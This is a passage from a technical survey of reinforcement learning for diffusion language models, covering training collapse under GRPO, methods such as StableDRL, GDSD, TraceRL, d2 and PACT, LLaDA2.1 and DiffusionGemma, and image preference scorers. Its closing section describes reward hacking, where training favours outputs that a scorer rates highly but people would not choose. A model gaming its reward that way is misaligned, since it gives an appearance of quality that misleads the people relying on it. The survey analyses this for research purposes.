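Several of these methods improve for hundreds of steps and then lose nearly everything they gained. A program checks the answers, so faults in a learned reward model can't be the cause. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (*Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, 2026) attribute the collapse to how GRPO's clipping responds to noisy ratios. When they trained all of LLaDA's parameters with GRPO, the reward collapsed after about 300 steps.

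If the current model and the old one are identical, the true ratio is 1, but noise that shifts the estimated log-ratio by 5 in either direction makes the estimated ratio 148 or 0.007. For a good answer, clipping stops the large ratio from having any effect. For a bad answer with an advantage of −1, GRPO takes the smaller of −148 and the clipped value of −1.2, so the update is 148 times its normal size.

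PPO includes this exception on purpose, to correct bad answers that have become more likely, but when the ratios are estimated, noise alone can trigger it. The resulting oversized update moves the model away from the one that generated the batch, which makes extreme ratios more likely at the next update, and the cycle can repeat. Zhong and colleagues saw estimated ratios as large as 100,000 for a single answer.

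Their method, StableDRL, makes two changes. It clips every ratio whatever the sign of the advantage, and it divides by the sum of the clipped ratios instead of the group size:

update = Σ_j clip(ρ_j) · A_j · g_j / Σ_j clip(ρ_j)

where g_j is the gradient of answer j's estimated log-probability. In their main experiments the ratio can't exceed 6. Take four answers with estimated ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 148, where the last answer is bad. GRPO multiplies the last answer's gradient by 148/4 = 37. StableDRL gives it a weight of 6/9, or 67%, and each of the others 11%. The update can no longer explode, but one noisy estimate can still dominate it.

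Both changes seem necessary. Training failed quickly without clipping and collapsed later without the new divisor. It also collapsed when the clipping limits were much looser, at about 100 or 1,000. In a stress test, Zhong and colleagues paired easy maskings with hard ones to produce extreme ratios. StableDRL lost only a little reward, while ESPO collapsed immediately.

Noisy ratios probably don't fully explain the collapse. ESPO divides by length, which turns an error of 5 over 256 tokens into a ratio of only 1.02, yet it also eventually collapsed in Zhong and colleagues' ordinary runs. SPG uses no ratio and collapsed too, which they attribute to reusing old answers without correction. Ordinary language models can fail in the same way even with exact probabilities. *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) describes a GRPO run on Countdown in which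 every update used fresh answers and a weak KL penalty, but the reward still fell to zero around step 900.

StableDRL trained all of LLaDA's parameters for more than 1,000 steps. Its average scores were 1.2 to 2.5 points above the best earlier ones on GSM8K, MATH500, Countdown and Sudoku. These modest gains suggest that the earlier methods had achieved most of the available improvement before they collapsed. Their reported scores came from their best checkpoints, or from training only small add-on matrices, which limits how much a model can change.

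The method also works on SDAR-8B, which generates text in blocks. Accuracy rose from 75.4% to 79.2% on MATH500 and from 11.8% to 16.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the gain there is between one and two more correct answers.

### Training without a likelihood ratio

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *GDSD* that better clipping still leaves a bias. The ELBO is only a bound on the text's log-probability, and it is computed for a different sampler from the one that generates the answers. Even a precise estimate of the ratio of two ELBOs therefore corrects for the wrong distribution.

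Their guided denoiser self-distillation (GDSD) starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which reweights the old model by the exponential of the reward. They apply the same reweighting to the network's predictions for a masked text. For an answer y and a masked copy y_t, let p(y|y_t) be the product of the probabilities of the hidden tokens. The loss is the average of

(log[p_θ(y|y_t) / p_old(y|y_t)] − ψA)² + β · (log[p_θ(y|y_t) / p_ref(y|y_t)])²

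where ψ sets how strongly the advantage A changes the predictions. Ignore the second term and let ψ = 1. An answer with an advantage of 0.4 should then have its hidden tokens become e^0.4 = 1.49 times as likely, and one with an advantage of −0.4 should have them become 0.67 times as likely. Once the model reaches these targets, the gradient is zero, and if it overshoots, the loss pulls it back. The log-ratio here is something to fit rather than a multiplier, so a noisy value can't blow up exponentially. The loss closely resembles the advantage regression that Choi and colleagues tested on images.

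The exact target also contains a normalising constant, a sum over every possible answer. Tang and colleagues either drop it or centre the predictions by subtracting from each token's log-probability the average over the vocabulary. On Dream-7B, average Sudoku accuracy was 71.8% with ESPO, 81.3% with GDSD without centring and 91.4% with centring. On Countdown, the figures were 66.8%, 67.5% and 83.5%, so nearly all of the gain over ESPO came from centring. With LLaDA, centring lowered Countdown accuracy from 83.1% to 80.4%, although training was more stable. Tang and colleagues suspect centring makes the model overfit to the training reward.

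The next table gives average accuracy for LLaDA, with GDSD in its plain version. The two rows for the untrained model come from the SPG and ESPO teams.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SPG team's tests | 75.5 | 31.7 | 17.5 | 19.9 |
| Untrained, ESPO team's tests | 75.9 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| diffu-GRPO, ESPO team's tests | 78.0 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
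| SPG | 83.0 | 38.4 | 69.9 | 90.0 |
| ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| StableDRL | 84.2 | 41.8 | 83.5 | 91.5 |
| GDSD | 85.4 | 40.6 | 83.1 | 89.4 |

All the later methods score far higher than diffu-GRPO on the puzzles, but how they rank against each other is uncertain. On MATH, the two teams' scores for the untrained model differ by 5.3 points, which is more than the gap between any two of the last four methods. ESPO's final MATH score is higher than SPG's, but SPG improved more over its own starting score, gaining 6.7 points compared with ESPO's 2.5.

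GDSD's results show that reinforcement learning can work without treating the ELBO as a likelihood. But GDSD also replaces GRPO's clipping and gives every update a finite target, so its results can't tell us how much harm the bias had done. Part of the mismatch also remains, because GDSD still trains on randomly masked copies of the answer, many of which the usual sampler would never produce while generating that answer.

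## Is it better to train on the path by which the text was generated?

SPG, ESPO and GDSD score a finished answer by masking parts of it again. The alternative approach records which tokens the sampler filled in at each step and trains on those steps, as DDPO does for images. In the run that produced "The cat fell asleep", the model filled in "The cat" first, then "asleep", then "fell". Training on this path changes the probability of "asleep" given "The cat ▢ ▢". Random masking might instead give the network "▢ cat fell ▢", which never occurred in that run.

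Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revolutionizing Reinforcement Learning Framework for Diffusion Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters in ordinary fine-tuning. They trained Dream-7B on 2,000 worked solutions in three ways, using equal computation, and tested its accuracy on MATH500. Training with random masks gave 45.1%. Masking one block of 16 tokens at a time, with only the earlier text visible, gave 52.6%. Filling in each solution in the model's own preferred order gave 54.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from taking the blocks from left to right, as SPG's block-wise masks also do, and following the exact path added only 1.8 points.

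### Which probability does the gradient need?

Pan and colleagues object that the likelihood of one path is not the likelihood of the answer. They are right about that. In the "A B" example, filling in A first gives a probability of 0.54, while the text as a whole has a probability of 0.39 when the order is random. But a policy gradient can do without the 0.39. Write z for a path and y(z) for the text it ends in. The probability of a text is the sum of the probabilities of its paths, and all of these paths earn the same reward, so the expected reward is

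J = Σ_y π(y) · R(y) = Σ_z π(z) · R(y(z))

Its gradient is therefore an average over sampled paths:

∇J = E[R(y(z)) · ∇log π(z)]

Suppose "A B" earns a reward of 1 and every other text earns 0. The sampler starts with A's position half the time, so the path that writes A and then B has a probability of ½ × 0.54 = 0.27. The formula gives 0.27/0.6 = 0.45 as the gradient with respect to the 0.6. Computing the text's total probability gives the same gradient, because raising the 0.6 to 0.61 raises the total from 0.39 to 0.3945. Su and colleagues proved that sampling the path adds noise but no bias.

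The objection is stronger against likelihood ratios. Suppose an update raises the probability of A given B from 0.8 to 0.95. The ratio is 1 for the path that starts with A and 1.19 for the path that starts with B, while the ratio for the text is 1.06. The old model started with A in 69% of the cases where it wrote "A B", so the path ratios average 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 1.19 = 1.06, which matches the text's ratio. If the path ratios are clipped at an upper limit of 1.1, their average falls to 1.03, even though the text's own ratio is within the limit. A path ratio is therefore a poor substitute for the text's ratio in a method like ESPO, which clips one ratio for the whole answer.

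A KL penalty on paths also differs from one on texts. Suppose both orders give every text the same probability, and training makes the sampler start with A's position 90% of the time instead of 50%. The distribution of texts doesn't change, so their KL divergence is zero, but the divergence between the paths is 0.37. The penalty on paths is, if anything, too strict, as it is in DPOK.

### Scoring a path in fewer passes

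LLaDA typically takes 128 steps to generate 256 tokens, and rescoring every step for each update would take far too much computation. The path-based methods differ mainly in how they avoid this.

TraceRL, the method of Wang, Yang and their co-authors, treats each newly filled-in token as an action. It uses PPO's clipped ratio, with each token's probability computed from the text as it stood before that step. To save passes through the model, it can merge neighbouring steps and score their tokens together. Models that generate in blocks hardly need this shortcut. SDAR, for example, uses blocks of four tokens, so each block takes at most four steps. One pass can score the same step in every block, so at most four passes are needed to score the whole path exactly.

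TraceRL can also train a value model, which predicts the final reward from a half-finished text. With the default settings, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the prediction made before its step. Suppose the prediction rises from 0.3 to 0.8 at one step and the answer earns a reward of 1. The tokens filled in at that step get an advantage of 0.7, and those at the next step get 0.2. The value model made training steadier, but the team used it only for their 4-billion-parameter model.

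Training with TraceRL on mathematics and coding tasks raised SDAR-8B's accuracy from 74.3% to 78.5% on MATH500 and from 18.5% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench-V2, a set of programming problems. The 4-billion-parameter model improved from 70.2% to 75.6% on MATH500.

AGRPO scores only a random sample of the steps. *Simple Policy Gradients for Reasoning with Diffusion Language Models* (Zhan, 2025) describes the resulting gradient estimates as unbiased. If a path has 128 steps and training scores 16 of them, multiplying the sum over those 16 by eight gives the right total on average. In the first version of the paper, Zhan reported accuracy up to 7.6 points higher than LLaDA's on GSM8K and 3.8 times LLaDA's on Countdown.

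The Countdown result is uncertain. Singh and Belilovsky (2026) report in *RL Post-Training Diffusion Language Models Along Their Own Generation Paths* that an earlier version of Zhan's paper gives 40.0% and the current one 79.7%. They got 42.2% when they ran the released code. Sampling the steps is probably not the problem, because when they scored 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps per path with their own path-based method on GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 88.4% and 89.4%.

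#### One pass for the whole path

*d2* (Wang, Turok and colleagues, 2025) computes every step's probability in a single pass. The network receives the finished answer and an equally long row of masks. Each mask can attend only to itself and to the tokens that came before it on the recorded path, and the real tokens follow a similar rule. The mask for "asleep" can therefore attend to "The cat" but not to "fell".

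The result is exact only if the model also generates text under these restrictions, and LLaDA does not. Its tokens had an average log-probability of −0.128 (a probability of about 0.88) along the paths it took to generate them, but the one-pass method gave −3.051 (about 0.05).

The team therefore tested the method on models built for this kind of generation. With a version of Qwen3-1.7B, it raised GSM8K accuracy from 62% to 67%, while diffu-GRPO reached 63% with the same amount of computation. They also rewarded a model with 190 million parameters for writing toxic text, which it rarely did before training. Its average toxicity score rose from −9.2 to −0.7, close to the maximum of 0. Using an approximate path likelihood instead raised the score to −1.5.

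For ordinary masked models, d2 uses that approximation, called StepMerge, which cuts the path into N segments and scores all the tokens in a segment from the text at the segment's start. With N = 1 this is the mean-field estimate of diffu-GRPO, and with one segment per step it is exact. On Sudoku, 16 segments worked about as well as 32 or 64, while training with very few did not reliably succeed. Wang, Turok and their co-authors prove an upper bound on the error, and this bound shrinks as N grows, but it is very loose. For 256 tokens, 128 steps and 16 segments, it allows an error of more than 560 in the average log-probability of a path.

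Training LLaDA with StepMerge raised its accuracy from 75.7% to 85.0% on GSM8K, from 35.4% to 41.6% on MATH500, from 19.9% to 56.6% on Countdown and from 11.8% to 91.9% on Sudoku.

### When the model chooses the order

The probability of a path also includes the choice of positions:

log π(z) = Σ_t [log P(positions filled in at step t) + log P(tokens at those positions)]

If the sampler picks positions at random, the first term does not depend on the model's parameters and drops out of the gradient. AGRPO's released settings use a random order, so its gradient is complete for the sampler it trains with. But in most uses the order depends on the model's confidence, and training changes that confidence. d2 ignores this effect, and its error analysis treats the timing of each token as independent of the parameters.

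Raajesh and colleagues prove with a two-word example that this can hide a way to improve. Suppose the reward is 1 if the first word is right, whatever the second word is. The model gets the first word right 90% of the time if it fills it in first, but only 50% of the time if it fills it in second. The model's confidence in a position is the probability of its most likely word there, and the chance of choosing a position is proportional to the square of that confidence. With a confidence of 0.9 in both positions, the model is equally likely to start with either word, and the expected reward is 0.70. Lowering the confidence in the second word to 0.5 makes the model start with the first word 76% of the time and raises the expected reward to 0.81.

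A gradient based on tokens alone can't produce this improvement. Once the order is fixed, the second word has no effect on the reward, so the updates to its probabilities cancel on average. The improvement comes from changing the probability of choosing the first position, which this gradient leaves out.

Raajesh and colleagues therefore replace the strict highest-confidence rule with a random choice that favours confident positions. The probability of this choice has a gradient, which they add to the gradient from the tokens. The same network passes supply both, so the extra term adds almost no computation. Their training still approximates the path, because it divides the 128 steps into 32 segments and scores 12 of them.

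They also trained LLaDA with StepMerge in an identical set-up without the position term. The table shows accuracy with 256-token answers:

| | GSM8K | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.2 | 32.4 | 35.5 | 41.2 |
| Tokens only | 83.3 | 39.1 | 39.9 | 50.1 |
| Tokens and positions | 85.9 | 42.2 | 43.1 | 52.8 |

The gains of 2.6 to 3.2 points look reliable, since final accuracy on GSM8K varied by at most 0.2 points across three runs. On GSM8K, the advantage grew to 4.4 points when the model could fill in any position in the answer instead of working through blocks of 32 positions. This fits the explanation, because the model then has more positions to choose from.

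*Learning Unmasking Policies for Diffusion Language Models* (2025) isolates the effect of the order in the opposite way. It trains only a policy that chooses which positions to unmask and always fills them with the most likely tokens, so any difference in reward within a group comes from the order.

However, Singh and Belilovsky found that training the order did not help their method, PACT. Accuracy on GSM8K was 89.1% without an order term, 87.7% with one based on the model's confidence and 88.6% with one from a separate small network. The difference between 89.1% and 88.6% is well within the margin of error. PACT isn't a policy gradient, so these results don't contradict the proof, but they suggest that a more complete objective won't always give a better model. Singh and Belilovsky point out that training the order through the model's confidence can disturb the values that the usual sampler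 relies on.

### How do path methods compare with masked copies?

The fairest comparisons change the likelihood estimate but keep the model, task and sampler the same. In these comparisons, following the generation path clearly beats the mean-field estimate. With equal computation, StepMerge outperformed diffu-GRPO on LLaDA in all four of d2's reasoning tasks, though only slightly on MATH500. On Dream-7B, StepMerge reached 91% on Sudoku, compared with 79% for diffu-GRPO, and 80% on GSM8K, compared with 73%. TraceRL also learned faster than training with random or complementary masks, both on mathematics with SDAR-4B and on code with a Dream model, but the evidence for this is limited to training curves.

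Against SPG, the path alone brings no clear benefit. Raajesh and colleagues compare these scores on GSM8K:

| Answer length | SPG | StepMerge, tokens only | Tokens and positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 81.0 |
| 256 | 83.9 | 83.3 | 85.9 |
| 512 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 87.1 |

The advantage over SPG appears only with the position term, and it is less certain for longer answers. SPG's 512-token score comes from its own paper, and its 256-token score from a rerun of its code, which gave 83.9% instead of the 86.1% SPG's developers had reported. The 128-token comparison is the fairest, because Raajesh and colleagues trained both methods on the same hardware with the same generation settings. Training with positions completed 290 updates per hour, compared with 360 for SPG, but reached SPG's final accuracy in about 15 hours instead of 18.

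Pan and colleagues' experiments on LLaDA are less favourable to path training. TraceRL and GDPO, which uses the ELBO, both took about 48 hours to converge on Sudoku, where TraceRL scored 25.6% and GDPO 25.7%. On Countdown, TraceRL scored 50.4% and GDPO 64.1%.

Pan and colleagues' own method, d-TreeRPO, reached 92.9% on Sudoku in the same time. It generates four versions of the first half of an answer and completes each in four ways, which gives 16 answers. The value of each first half is the average reward of its four completions, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of all four first halves. If the values are 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0, the advantages are 0.5, 0, −0.25 and −0.25. Pan and colleagues also prove that a one-pass likelihood estimate is more accurate when the model's predictions are confident, so they add a loss that makes the model more confident late in training.

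The success of d-TreeRPO owes little to accurate probabilities. It scores each half of an answer in one pass, and these estimates typically differed from the tokens' average probability over random orders by a factor of 3.5 to 4.3. Most of the improvement came from better credit assignment, although Pan and colleagues' objection concerns the likelihood. When they used the same tree but gave every token the final reward, accuracy on Sudoku fell to 22.4%, whereas removing the confidence loss lowered it only to 89.8%.

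PACT also assigns credit to individual steps. It learns to predict the reward of each half-finished text, divided by β, and trains the model so that the log-probability of the tokens filled in at each step differs from the reference model's by the change in this prediction. If the prediction rises from 4 to 5, those tokens should become e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model. PACT scored 2.6 points higher than AGRPO on GSM8K after 50 GPU-hours each, and 5.1 points higher after 150. The two methods used different block sizes and filling orders in training, so credit assignment may not explain the whole difference.

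The next table collects results for LLaDA, mostly with 256-token answers.

| Method | Tested by | GSM8K | MATH500 | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceRL | Pan and colleagues | 80.3 | 35.6 | 50.4 | 25.6 |
| d-TreeRPO | Pan and colleagues | 81.2 | 37.7 | 71.1 | 92.9 |
| AGRPO | Singh and Belilovsky | 85.1 | 37.2 | 42.2 | 83.2 |
| d2 (StepMerge) | Wang, Turok and colleagues | 85.0 | 41.6 | 56.6 | 91.9 |
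| Tokens and positions | Raajesh and colleagues | 85.9 | 42.2 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| PACT | Singh and Belilovsky | 89.1 | 44.4 | 79.9 | 99.5 |

These scores don't show which method is best. Some teams put three solved Sudoku puzzles in the prompt and others put none, which changes the untrained model's accuracy from about 7–12% to 27%. Singh and Belilovsky tested AGRPO and PACT under the same conditions, but AGRPO had trained on paths in random order and then had to generate text in order of confidence.

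There is also no fair comparison on LLaDA between these methods and ESPO, StableDRL or GDSD, the strongest recent methods that use masked copies. The papers that introduced the path-based methods also report no tests with a reward model trained on human preferences for helpful answers. Such a reward would be a harder test for d-TreeRPO and PACT in particular, because errors in the final score would also affect the credit they give to each step.

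## What has reinforcement learning achieved in large diffusion language models?

Most of the experiments so far have trained models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on one kind of task at a time. Two teams have described reinforcement learning in larger, general-purpose models. Ant Group's LLaDA2.1, from February 2026, comes in versions with 16 and 100 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, from June 2026, has 25.2 billion parameters, of which about 3.8 billion are active for each token.

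### LLaDA2.1: one ratio from many blocks

Like LLaDA2.0, LLaDA2.1 writes text in blocks from left to right. LLaDA2.0's DPO stage scored all the blocks of an answer in one pass, and Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, use the same trick to estimate the likelihood ratio for reinforcement learning. Their method, ELBO-based block-level policy optimisation (EBPO), maximises PPO's clipped objective with one ratio ρ for the whole answer:

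log ρ ≈ Σ_n w_n Σ_b [log p_θ(block b | z_n, x) − log p_old(block b | z_n, x)]

Here x is the prompt, n runs over a few noise levels with weights w_n, and b runs over the blocks. The input z_n pairs a copy of the answer masked at noise level n with a clean copy, as in LLaDA2.0.

Suppose "The cat fell asleep" is split into two blocks of two words, with "cat" and "fell" masked. The network predicts "cat" from "The ▢" and "fell" from "The cat" followed by "▢ asleep". It makes both predictions in the same pass, even though the second requires a finished first block. If the current model gives "cat" and "fell" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, and the old model gave them 0.75 and 0.4, the ratio with a weight of 1 is (0.8 × 0.5)/(0.75 × 0.4) = 1.33.

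A 1,024-token answer has 32 blocks of 32 tokens, so one pass over a double-length input replaces 32 separate passes. Bie and colleagues say this is "orders of magnitude" faster but give no timings.

Bie and colleagues also don't explain how they keep the ratio from becoming enormous. ESPO does this by dividing the summed differences by the answer's length. EBPO's weights could include such a division, but Bie and colleagues don't give the weights' values or describe the rewards.

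LLaDA2.1's main novelty is that it can replace words it has already written. At each step, it fills a masked position if the most likely word has a high enough probability, and overwrites an existing word if a different word does. For example, it could write "The cat was asleep" and then change "was" to "fell". Editing creates even more ways to generate each text, which a likelihood based on masking alone misses. Bie and colleagues list integrating editing into reinforcement learning as future work.

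With editing, the model can run in a fast setting, which accepts doubtful words and corrects them later, or in a slower, more careful one. The averages below cover 33 benchmarks.

| | LLaDA2.0 | LLaDA2.1, fast | LLaDA2.1, careful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion parameters: average score | 72.4 | 72.3 | 73.5 |
| Tokens per pass | 3.1 | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 82.6 | 83.4 | 83.6 |
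| 16 billion parameters: average score | 63.4 | 62.1 | 63.9 |
| Tokens per pass | 2.6 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| IFEval | 80.8 | 81.3 | 83.2 |

Bie and colleagues credit reinforcement learning with improving reasoning and instruction following, but they report no scores for a version trained without it. The larger model's 1.1-point gain in the careful setting therefore reflects everything that changed since LLaDA2.0, including the editing and the training for it. The model improved from 62.3 to 67.3 on GPQA's science questions and from 82.3 to 88.9 on a set of logic puzzles, but got worse on five of the eight coding benchmarks.

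Sampler settings alone can produce changes of this size. When Bie and colleagues let the larger model also edit earlier blocks, its average on ten benchmarks in the fast setting rose from 70.7 to 72.7 without further training. Any benefit from reinforcement learning could easily be smaller than this two-point gain.

The successor, LLaDA2.2, uses reinforcement learning for the editing itself. 网易's *全球首个Agentic扩散模型来了* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that the model can also delete and insert words, and that it learns when to do so from the results of its actions in multi-step tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well a model fixes faults in real software, switching on this kind of editing raised the score from 35.8 to 44.4. The article attributes the gain to editing, not to reinforcement learning.

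### DiffusionGemma: higher rewards in fewer steps

*DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes converting Gemma 4 26B A4B, an autoregressive model that had already been post-trained, into the diffusion model DiffusionGemma. The conversion used less than a tenth as many training tokens as Gemma 4 itself. Supervised fine-tuning first taught the network to repair noisy text. A second stage, sampler distillation and reinforcement learning (SD·RL), then trained it to earn higher rewards and to use fewer denoising steps. Distillation here means teaching a model to produce in a few steps the output that would otherwise take it many.

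The noise consists of random tokens instead of masks, as in multinomial diffusion. Generation starts from a "canvas" of 256 random tokens. At each step, the network gives probabilities for every position, and the sampler keeps the tokens with the least uncertainty and replaces the rest with new random ones. Kept tokens can still change at later steps. Once a canvas is finished, its text is fixed and the next one begins.

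#### How confidence shortens generation

The sampler measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p over the possible tokens. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 for an even choice between two. Generation stops early when the average entropy over the canvas is at most 0.005 and the most likely text is the same as one step before. If 255 positions are certain and one is an even choice between two tokens, the average is 0.0027, which is low enough. With two evenly split positions it is 0.0054, and generation continues. Google lists 12 to 16 steps as typical, with a limit of 48.

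During SD·RL, the model generates its own training trajectories with a generous limit on the number of steps. The joint objective uses these trajectories to increase the reward and to teach the model to produce equally good text in fewer steps. Training lowers the entropy, so the stopping rule takes effect sooner and the next batch of trajectories is shorter. Training on those shorter trajectories lowers the entropy again. Because of this loop, generation kept getting faster after the reward had levelled off, so the DiffusionGemma team found it worthwhile to continue training.

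The stopping rule depends on the model's confidence, though, which can be high even when the output is nonsense. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model often fell into repetition when limited to 48 steps. In one example, it reasoned correctly about a genetics question, then repeated the digit 1 and never gave an answer. Repetition is highly predictable, so the entropy collapsed and generation stopped early, which made this version's low step counts misleading. After SD·RL, the model answered the same question correctly, and such loops were rare.

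#### What SD·RL changed

The quality measure was the average score on GPQA-Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, and LiveCodeBench-v6, a programming benchmark. SD·RL raised this average by 10 points, to about 71. It also raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20 and cut outputs to nearly half their length, so each answer took roughly an eighth as many passes.

The baseline was probably not the version that kept falling into loops, because five tokens per pass means about 50 steps per canvas, and the loops appeared under a limit of 48. The fine-tuned model performed better with more steps, up to 192.

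The shorter outputs are unusual, since reinforcement learning often makes autoregressive models reason for longer. The team regard the brevity as a side effect of SD·RL that adds speed but loses some of the benefit of longer reasoning. Extra denoising steps can't make up for the lost reasoning. After SD·RL, scores improve up to 48 steps per canvas but hardly at all beyond that.

The reward's share of the 10-point gain is unknown because the team did not report a version trained only for reward or only for fewer steps. The paper and its appendices also omit the formula for the joint loss. Distillation alone might have removed many of the loops, and even ordinary fine-tuning can greatly reduce the number of steps. When the team fine-tuned the finished model on solved 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles, without any reward, its accuracy rose from 0% to 84% and the average number of steps fell from 41 to 11.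 Fine-tuning on medical questions, however, raised the number of steps from 18 to 32.

### How does DiffusionGemma compare with its parent?

DiffusionGemma can still write one token at a time, like Gemma 4, so two ways of generating text can be compared with the same parameters. In the table, the first three result columns are for models that write out their reasoning before answering, and the last is for Gemma 4 without that reasoning.

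| | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, one token at a time | Gemma 4 | Gemma 4, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 | 80.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 | 73.7 |
| LiveCodeBench-v6 | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 72.6 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 | 79.0 |
| IFEval | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 | 97.8 |
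| Average of the seven benchmarks used for timing | 80.8 | 86.3 | 89.3 | 83.9 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,001 | 5,184 | 7,207 | 1,816 |
| Tokens per second | 1,479 | 204 | 303 | 303 |

The DiffusionGemma team give several reasons for the gap between DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4:

- They converted an autoregressive model instead of pretraining a diffusion model from the start.
- They kept supervised fine-tuning fairly short to save computation, although scores were still rising.
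- SD·RL aims at speed and gives up some quality to get it.
- The architecture, training settings and data came from Gemma 4 and may not suit diffusion.

They did not test these explanations separately, but the second column of results helps distinguish them. On AIME, switching DiffusionGemma to writing one token at a time recovers 15.1 of the 19.2 points it lost, without changing its parameters, so most of that loss comes from the way it generates text, including the shorter answers that diffusion produces. The same switch recovers only 2.3 of 8.0 points on LiveCodeBench and 3.9 of 14.0 on Tau2 Retail, so most of the loss on those tasks must come from how the conversion changed the parameters. On IFEval, DiffusionGemma lost little, and the switch recovers none of it.

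Judging by the last column, brevity doesn't seem to be the main problem. Gemma 4 without reasoning writes less than half as many tokens as DiffusionGemma with reasoning, yet scores three points higher on average.

That column also allows a fairer speed comparison. Dividing tokens per answer by tokens per second gives about 3 seconds per answer for DiffusionGemma, 24 for Gemma 4 with reasoning and 6 for Gemma 4 without it. DiffusionGemma is therefore nearly nine times as fast as its parent in the same mode, but only about twice as fast as Gemma 4 without reasoning, which is also slightly more accurate than DiffusionGemma. These speeds are for one user on one H100 GPU, with Gemma 4 using a small extra network to draft tokens ahead. From around 32 simultaneous users, Gemma 4 produces more text in total.

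Announcing the model, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026), in *DiffusionGemma*, recommend standard Gemma 4 wherever quality matters most.

Comparing DiffusionGemma with LLaDA2.1 is harder. The DiffusionGemma team tested the 100-billion-parameter version of LLaDA2.1 in its fast setting. It scored 80.0 on AIME 2026, well above DiffusionGemma, but only 39.4 on LiveCodeBench-v6. It also scored only 45.0 on GSM8K, whereas Bie and colleagues report 89.2 in the same setting on GSM-Plus, a harder variant of that test. A difference in prompts, other settings or answer extraction probably explains the low GSM8K score. Such differences may have affected other results too, so the comparison is weak evidence of which team's reinforcement learning worked better.

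### How much of this is preference alignment?

Human preferences played some part in DiffusionGemma's training, at least indirectly. SD·RL used data adapted from Gemma 4's reinforcement learning and targeted helpfulness as well as mathematics, coding and instruction following. The team do not explain how they scored helpfulness or how much of the data concerned it. They plot a single average reward for all the tasks, which could have risen through improvements in mathematics and coding alone.

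DiffusionGemma's final tests don't show whether people prefer its answers, because none of the 20 benchmarks has people, or even an automatic judge, choose the better of two answers. IFEval comes closest to everyday requests, but it checks requirements such as a word limit, which a useless reply can also meet. LLaDA2.1's "Agent & Alignment" tests, like LLaDA2.0's, cover only instruction following and tool use. An automatic judge did score LLaDA 1.5, a much smaller model, on its answers to open-ended requests.

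Fast generation may also do the most harm on open-ended requests. Bie and colleagues found that LLaDA2.1 loses little accuracy on code and mathematics in its fast setting but can produce "undesirable output" in general conversation, for which they recommend the careful setting. Their 33 benchmarks include no general conversation, so they would barely detect this problem.

The same may be true of DiffusionGemma, whose training rewards certainty. Concentrating probability on one answer does little harm in mathematics, where a problem usually has only one right answer, but a model with very low entropy may keep writing similar poems when many different ones would be good. The DiffusionGemma team did not measure how varied the outputs were before and after SD·RL.

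Even if people liked DiffusionGemma's answers, SD·RL might not be the reason, because Gemma 4 had already learned to be helpful before the conversion. To find out, researchers could ask people to compare answers from Gemma 4, from the model after supervised fine-tuning, and from the model after SD·RL. Adding a version trained only to use fewer steps would separate the effect of the reward from the effect of distillation.

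Newer commercial models are more capable, but their developer has published less about the training. *Inception's Mercury 3* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the diffusion model Inception released in October 2026 is more than 40 times the size of the company's first. On Inception's own benchmarks, it outscores GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, two low-cost autoregressive models, and runs four to eight times as fast. No outside group had published a test of it when it came out. Inception's *Introducing Mercury 2.5* says that, for the previous version, the company used customer feedback and failures in real use to improve its tests and decide what to train on. Unlike the benchmarks above, this feedback reflects the judgement of actual users, but Inception does not explain whether it served as a reward, as preference pairs or only as a guide to choosing data.

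## When the preference score rises, do the images get better?

Almost every gain in image quality described above was measured as a rise in an automatic score. Asking people is slow and expensive, so researchers use networks that predict what people would choose. The predictions are imperfect, and training reinforces any image that scores well, even if people would not choose it.

### What the scorers learned

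The LAION aesthetic predictor, one of the rewards that Black and colleagues used, scores an image without using the prompt, so a beautiful photograph of a dog gets the same score whether the prompt asked for a dog or a bus. The other scorers in the table use the prompt and were trained on people's choices between images. The last column shows how often each scorer predicts human choices outside its training data. Each scorer's developers measured its accuracy, except for the aesthetic predictor, which the ImageReward and PickScore teams tested.

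| Scorer | Learned from | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | 176,000 ratings of single images | About 57% |
| ImageReward | 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | 65% |
| PickScore | Web users' choices in Pick-a-Pic | 70% |
| HPSv2 | 798,000 choices between images | 83% |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million comparisons | 77% |

The test sets differ, so HPSv2's 83% doesn't show that it is a better scorer than HPSv3. No scorer could reach 100%, because people disagree about which image is better. On PickScore's test set, human experts predicted the users' choices only 68% of the time.

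Vision-language judges are larger models that process images and text together. UnifiedReward gives separate scores from 1 to 5 for agreement with the prompt, coherence and style, while DeQA rates image quality alone. Some judges, such as RewardDance, write an assessment before they give a score. RewardDance's developers found that this makes reward hacking harder, according to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026).

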